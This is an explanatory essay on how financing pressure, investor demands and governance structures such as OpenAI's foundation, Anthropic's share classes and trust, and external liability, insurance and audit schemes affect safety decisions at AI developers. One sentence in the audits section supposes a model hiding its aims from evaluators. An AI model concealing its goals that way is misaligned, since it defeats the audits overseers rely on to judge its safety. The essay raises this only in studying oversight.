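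The first two worries are nearly the opposite of a fear that AI will become too powerful. An investor who doubts that data centers will pay for themselves fears that AI will earn too little or too late. The worry about the elections is more closely connected to harm. People who own no shares can vote for politicians who promise to restrict AI, and investors then have to care what those people think.

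Journalists partly guess at why the market fell on a given day, so some investors may have sold for other reasons. A sudden fall also reveals little about whether investors worry about the distant future, because an investor who had always expected serious harm in 2045 would have no new reason to sell that day.

### Would less money make developers more careful?

A long funding slump would probably slow AI development, because training runs and new data centers cost so much. Researchers would then have more time to learn how to control each generation of models. If every developer ran short of money at once, none would fall behind by waiting. Investors would also stop rewarding whoever is first, which would reduce the hostility between developers that makes races dangerous.

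But companies in other industries tend to take less care when they are short of money. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that workers' injury rates rose when companies had more debt or their cash flow unexpectedly fell, and dropped when companies had an unexpected windfall. The drop after windfalls suggests that companies had wanted to spend more on safety but couldn't afford to, rather than that bad management had made them both poor and dangerous.

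AI developers' long compute contracts could make such cuts worse. Suppose a company has a $100 billion budget and spends $60 billion of it on compute that it can't cancel and $5 billion on safety staff. If the budget falls to $80 billion, the company has $20 billion left for everything else, half as much as before. If it cut these other expenses equally, it would have half as many people checking how it used the same number of chips. A manager who had to protect sales might cut the safety staff by more than half.

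Unused chips could also help safety research. In a slump, the developer would need fewer chips to serve customers but would still have to pay for them. Safety researchers who had struggled to get compute during the boom could then use the idle chips at almost no extra cost. But the teams that train new models would want the same chips, and might argue that only a better model could bring the customers back.

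A company near bankruptcy also has a reason to gamble. Its shareholders are about to lose everything, so a reckless release might save their investment, and they would lose little more if it failed. Lenders would object to the risk, but they also want to be paid on time.

How a loss of funding affects the race depends on which company runs out of money. If investors would no longer fund either OpenAI or Anthropic, OpenAI would probably be the first to have to cut costs or find new sales, because it has less cash to spare, while a richer rival kept going. If OpenAI failed or merged with another developer, the race would have one fewer competitor. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect that to help, while Polborn's earlier model suggests that the remaining companies could become more reckless.

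Running short of money is also safer before a company signs its contracts than afterwards. A developer that can't raise $100 billion to order new data centers only has to grow more slowly, while one that has already ordered them, as Anthropic has, still has to pay for them.

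## Can a company's legal structure protect it from its investors' demands?

No legal structure can protect a developer from the lenders and suppliers it has promised to pay, but a company can decide in its founding documents how much power its shareholders get. OpenAI and Anthropic both used that freedom to give people who don't represent investors a say over the company.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

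Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of an ordinary corporation have to serve its shareholders' financial interests. In 2010, after eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-ads site Craigslist, sued the site's founders, a Delaware court struck down a takeover defense they had adopted to protect its public-spirited culture. These directors still have a lot of freedom, and a court will seldom second-guess them if they delay a product because they think a scandal would cost shareholders more in the end. They get into legal trouble mainly if they admit that a decision will lose shareholders money and go ahead anyway.

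Delaware law allows the directors of a public benefit corporation to sacrifice returns for the public interest but doesn't require them to. They have to balance the two, but the law doesn't say how much weight to give each. Suppose a board has to choose between releasing a model now to secure $12 billion and testing it for another three months. Either choice would probably survive in court if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that at least some people of sound judgment would approve.

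Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. They need to own 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, 2 percent would be $30 billion, so the $2 million threshold applies, which was about 24,000 shares at the offering price. Many funds can therefore sue Anthropic, but they have little reason to do it on the public's behalf. If they won, the benefit would go to the company or the public, and the share price might fall. People harmed by a model can't use this law unless they own enough shares.

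A company can also change or abandon its public benefit purpose. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one with the board's approval and a simple majority vote of shareholders, unless its charter requires more. Anthropic's purpose in 2021 was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and Willison (2026) found that later documents replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. Elon Musk's xAI, which had a similar legal status in Nevada, dropped it by May 2024. Hardly anybody seems to have noticed until CNBC reported the change more than a year later.

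### OpenAI as a charity with investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose. State attorneys general can sue a charity that fails to do so, which gave OpenAI's mission a public enforcer, unlike the mission of a public benefit corporation.

By 2019, the founders had decided that donations would never pay for enough compute. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit board's control and capped its investors' returns. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A cap gives investors less reason to gamble on an enormous success, but this one wouldn't have changed the decision of the venture fund in the earlier example, which was gambling on a 40-fold return.

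On November 17, 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote and learned of the decision shortly before the public did. It offered to hire Altman and anybody who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

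Employees had several reasons to want Altman back. Many trusted him, and the board never gave them a convincing explanation for firing him. They also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to happen if the company collapsed. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI at the time.

Investors got what they wanted although they had no votes on the board. The directors had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but they needed employees to keep working and Microsoft to keep supplying compute. A board that wanted to stop a profitable model would need the same cooperation.

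### Can guardians do too much?

Critics usually expect directors like OpenAI's to be too weak. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, wrote in 2023 that "even creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive". A note in the Harvard Law Review called employees with shares "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than the mission. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) warn of the opposite danger, that people who can override investors and answer to nobody may act so drastically that they hurt both the investors and the mission.

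The main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to a board of independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop licensing its ice cream to a company in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had wanted to prevent.

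Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's board failed in the same way. Altman returned, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI. Fried and Reiter conclude that few companies will choose such a structure again. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati didn't use one at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

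Two failures are a small sample, and it isn't clear that the OpenAI dismissal was about safety. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concern about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, nobody has seen what happens when a nonprofit board tries to stop a dangerous model. Such a board might be more likely to succeed if it could show the staff a specific test result. It might also be less likely to succeed, because stopping a model would cost employees money even if they kept the chief executive they wanted.

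### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI's investors wanted to remove the cap on their returns, and SoftBank made half of its 2025 investment depend on a restructuring. OpenAI first proposed a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and completed a different one in October. The business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

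The attorneys general set conditions that go well beyond what Delaware law usually requires. On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only the mission, so they can't weigh a danger against shareholders' profits. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own standards, and the committee's chair can't sit on the company's board. The Foundation must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

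On paper, OpenAI's directors have the strictest safety duty at any leading developer. They must ignore returns once they recognize a question as one of safety, while Anthropic's directors must balance safety against returns. But almost any launch date could be described as either a commercial or a safety question, and managers decide what reaches the committee and how they present it.

Fried doubts that the new directors are any more constrained than the old ones were in 2023. He told Gioino that they are "probably not going to do anything crazy" soon, but that a structure has to work for decades, with people who aren't yet known. Nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, which makes it awkward for one board to overrule the other. Fried also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if the structure makes it hard to go public at a good price.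 If the attorneys general agreed, investors would have weakened the safeguards just by offering less for the shares.

### What came out in Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it tens of millions of dollars, sued over its move away from its nonprofit structure. A jury rejected the $150 billion suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict didn't settle whether money had changed how OpenAI judged risk.

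The evidence suggested that OpenAI's legal structure had followed from its need for money. In December 2018, Musk himself warned in an email that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He had earlier wanted majority control of a for-profit version, and later proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. Greg Brockman evidently cared about both the mission and the money. In private notes from 2017, he worried about whether it would be honest to claim a commitment to the nonprofit, and also asked what would make him worth $1 billion. Former board members testified that Altman had misled them, and directors can't restrain a company if its managers control what the directors know.

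### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic could design its structure from the start, and several of its founders had seen OpenAI's from the inside. Its prospectus divides money and power among five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Share in profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
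| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| N | Mainly strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust has five seats, and the trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it tries to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that in October 2026 the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz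 thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

An ordinary trust serves particular people, such as somebody's grandchildren. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a "purpose trust", which serves an aim instead. Its trustees therefore don't have to make money for anyone, but there are also no beneficiaries to complain if they do a poor job.

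The founders' single Class F share decides general votes and elects the directors the trust doesn't choose, and new stock can't dilute it. The founders could give away nearly all their other shares and keep control, and each has pledged to give away 80 percent. The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days.

If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. Investors could therefore decide a dispute over safety if it reached a general vote, although most questions about releasing a model would never reach one.

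Public shareholders otherwise have almost no say, but they bought the shares anyway. Shares like these have become common. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock. Lichtenberg reports that since 1980, technology companies with several classes have outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. Giving up votes probably didn't cause the higher returns, since investors accept worse terms from the companies they most want to own.

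### Who would win a fight over a delay?

Suppose Anthropic has a model that would bring in $12 billion, and the trustees want to hold it back for six months of further tests. They can't order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the company's prospectus, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can try to persuade the directors, and they can ask for an outside review of the company's risk report, which might give them evidence.

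The directors can order a delay and replace a chief executive who refuses. But the directors chosen by the trustees have to balance all the company's obligations, so they might disagree with the trustees. The trustees could then replace them, but that takes time, and the new directors would have to decide about a technical danger soon after arriving.

An empty seat can also deprive a trust of its board majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous account of the company's charter before the public offering, lists seven board seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of the four had been empty since May, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Amodei, broke ties, so he would have decided the outcome if the board had split along those lines in early October.

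If the founders objected to the delay, their Class F share wouldn't let them dismiss the trust's directors in an ordinary vote. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The cover page is consistent with his reading, since it gives the trust the power to choose a majority of directors only "generally" and gives employees a class of stock for limited matters. However, it doesn't confirm the details, because it doesn't describe an override or the vote required for one. *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an AI-written analysis, adds weak support by describing the employees' class as voting only in "specialised governance disputes".

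*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected years ago that stockholders could apparently change or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic hadn't published. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and think it prevents a disaster like Ben & Jerry's, because trustees who know that investors can remove them won't go too far. They acknowledge that it also makes the trustees less able to protect the public.

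If Mowshowitz is right, the people with the switch are now mainly insiders. Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes, but employees do have a say. OpenAI's employees defeated its board in 2023 by threatening to quit, and Anthropic's structure would then give its staff a formal version of that power. How they would use it depends partly on what they own. At the offering price, each founder's roughly 240 million Class A shares were worth about $20 billion, or $4 billion after the pledged donations. Most employees have far less, so a delay that cut the share price by a tenth might affect their plans more than a founder's.

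The outcome of a dispute would depend on who was on each side:

| Who wants the delay | Who objects | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and trustees | Public shareholders | The delay goes ahead. Shareholders can sell, or bring a lawsuit that they would probably lose |
| Founders | Trustees | The delay probably goes ahead, unless the trust's directors intervene |
| Trustees | Founders, without the employees | The trustees can win if their directors agree and don't back down |
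| Trustees | Founders and most employees | The founders probably win, through an override or because staff threaten to leave |

The structure protects the founders from shareholders, but it gives the public much weaker protection from the founders. When Amodei delayed the next model in November, no shareholder could have stopped him. If he had wanted to go faster than the trustees thought safe, they could have stopped him only with resolute directors and a staff that was not united behind him.

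The trustees might have some influence even without winning a vote. If four respected people with no shares resigned and explained why, customers, regulators and worried employees would notice. The founders would want to avoid that, so they may compromise before anyone outside hears of a disagreement. This makes the trust hard to evaluate, because outsiders would see no dispute whether the trustees had succeeded privately or failed to act.

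The balance will also change once enough founders have left and the Class F share has gone. The trust will still choose most of the directors, and public shareholders will have the general vote. The trustees would have more power relative to management, but they would face shareholders who bought in for growth and have no particular attachment to the mission.

### Google and Meta

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI labs are part of ordinary listed companies. Nobody at either company has a legal duty to put safety above profit, but the companies' founders hold enough votes to ignore other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of Meta's votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. Investors could do little except sell their shares if he delayed a model for a year or released one against all his researchers' advice.

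DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that Google set up an ethics board. They later spent years asking for more independence, including a legal structure like a nonprofit's, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. A subsidiary with a single owner is in a weak position even if it has a formal mission, a problem that *Social Mission Impossible* (2024) describes using Ben & Jerry's as its example. The parent can replace the directors, and there is no other shareholder to object.

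Diversified investors can't rely on the courts to stop one company from harming the others they own. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage its conduct did to other companies in investors' portfolios. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2024 because directors of an ordinary corporation have to look after the value of that corporation. Under that rule, an index fund would have no claim against an AI developer even if it stood to lose more from an AI disaster than it gained from owning the developer's shares. It might have a better claim against a public benefit corporation, whose directors also have to consider people outside the company.

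### Do companies with guardians behave better?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control when the company rushed the final checks on GPT-4o. By several insiders' accounts, the company also failed to give its superalignment team the promised compute while under the board's control. Anthropic's trust was in place when the company dropped its promise to pause. Google, which has no such body, published a model card about three weeks late. xAI had already given up its status as a benefit corporation when it released Grok 4 without a model card. These cases don't suggest that any particular legal form reliably prevents neglect.

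OpenAI and Anthropic announced the clearest delays for safety in 2026, as one would expect if their structures helped. But several of those delays followed security failures, and delays at a large company with many products are easier to miss. The founders of both companies also worried about AI before they chose a structure. This may be another selection effect, in which people who would have been careful anyway are more likely to set up a trust.

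Following a single company through a change of structure would be more informative. xAI dropped its public benefit corporation status in 2024, OpenAI restructured in 2025 and Anthropic sold shares to the public in 2026. Researchers could compare testing times, unfinished tests and overruled safety objections before and after each change. They would need board minutes to find the overruled objections. Even then, three companies wouldn't settle much, especially since their products were changing at the same time.

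Even a perfect legal structure affects only the company that has it. Fried and Reiter expect companies without guardians to rush for whatever profits a company with guardians gives up. Employees can also pursue those profits by moving to a rival, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do.

### Changing the incentives from outside

Governments can change what a risky decision costs, whoever controls the company. Each of the main proposals deals with a different cause of neglect:

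| Measure | Cause it addresses best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Harm to strangers that costs the company nothing | The company may be unable to pay, or nobody can prove the cause |
| Compulsory insurance | Damage larger than the company's assets | Insurers can't cover the largest disasters |
| Independent audits | Wishful thinking, and staff who all think alike | Bad findings may have no consequences |
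| Binding common rules | The race | Rivals abroad, and rules that are badly chosen |

Liability may not persuade executives to take precautions if they underestimate the risk. Suppose an accident would cost a company $100 billion in damages, and three months of tests cost $1 billion. An executive who correctly thinks the tests would cut the risk from 3 percent to 1 percent expects them to save $2 billion, so she runs them. A colleague whose shares have made him optimistic thinks the tests would cut the risk from 1 percent to a third of a percent. He expects them to save only about $670 million, so he skips them, even though the company would pay the same damages after an accident.

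Insurance could change his decision. An insurer that estimates the risk correctly would charge about $2 billion less if the company ran the tests, so he would save money by testing even if he thought the insurer was far too pessimistic. This works only if the insurer judges the risk well and can check that the company ran the tests. Insurers have little experience with AI disasters, and one that competes for customers has a reason to be optimistic too.

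Auditors have a similar problem if the company they examine chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Some factories hired their own pollution auditors, as usual. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported far fewer polluting factories as clean, and the factories then cut their pollution. A pollution reading is much easier to check than a judgment about whether a model is hiding its aims, but AI evaluators could be paid in the same way. A regulator could assign them to developers from a common pool and bar developers from editing the evaluators' reports.

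The Gujarat factories also faced a regulator that could punish them. An audit of an AI company would do less if it only confirmed what the directors already suspected, especially if a rival was about to launch. Rules that applied to every company would reduce the pressure to rush, because rivals would have to wait too. They would also strengthen a board like OpenAI's in 2023, since employees would gain less by moving to a rival that had to run the same tests. But a rule covering only the United States would leave out Chinese developers, and a law that specified today's tests could soon require the wrong ones.

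Slow harms are harder to deal with because liability comes too late to affect this year's decisions and audits before a launch can't find them. Lawmakers could require developers to pay into a compensation fund now, in proportion to how many people use their models, and refund part of the money later if long-term studies found little damage. Managers would see a cost in this year's accounts, and the possible refund would give the company a financial reason to let researchers carry out those studies on its users.
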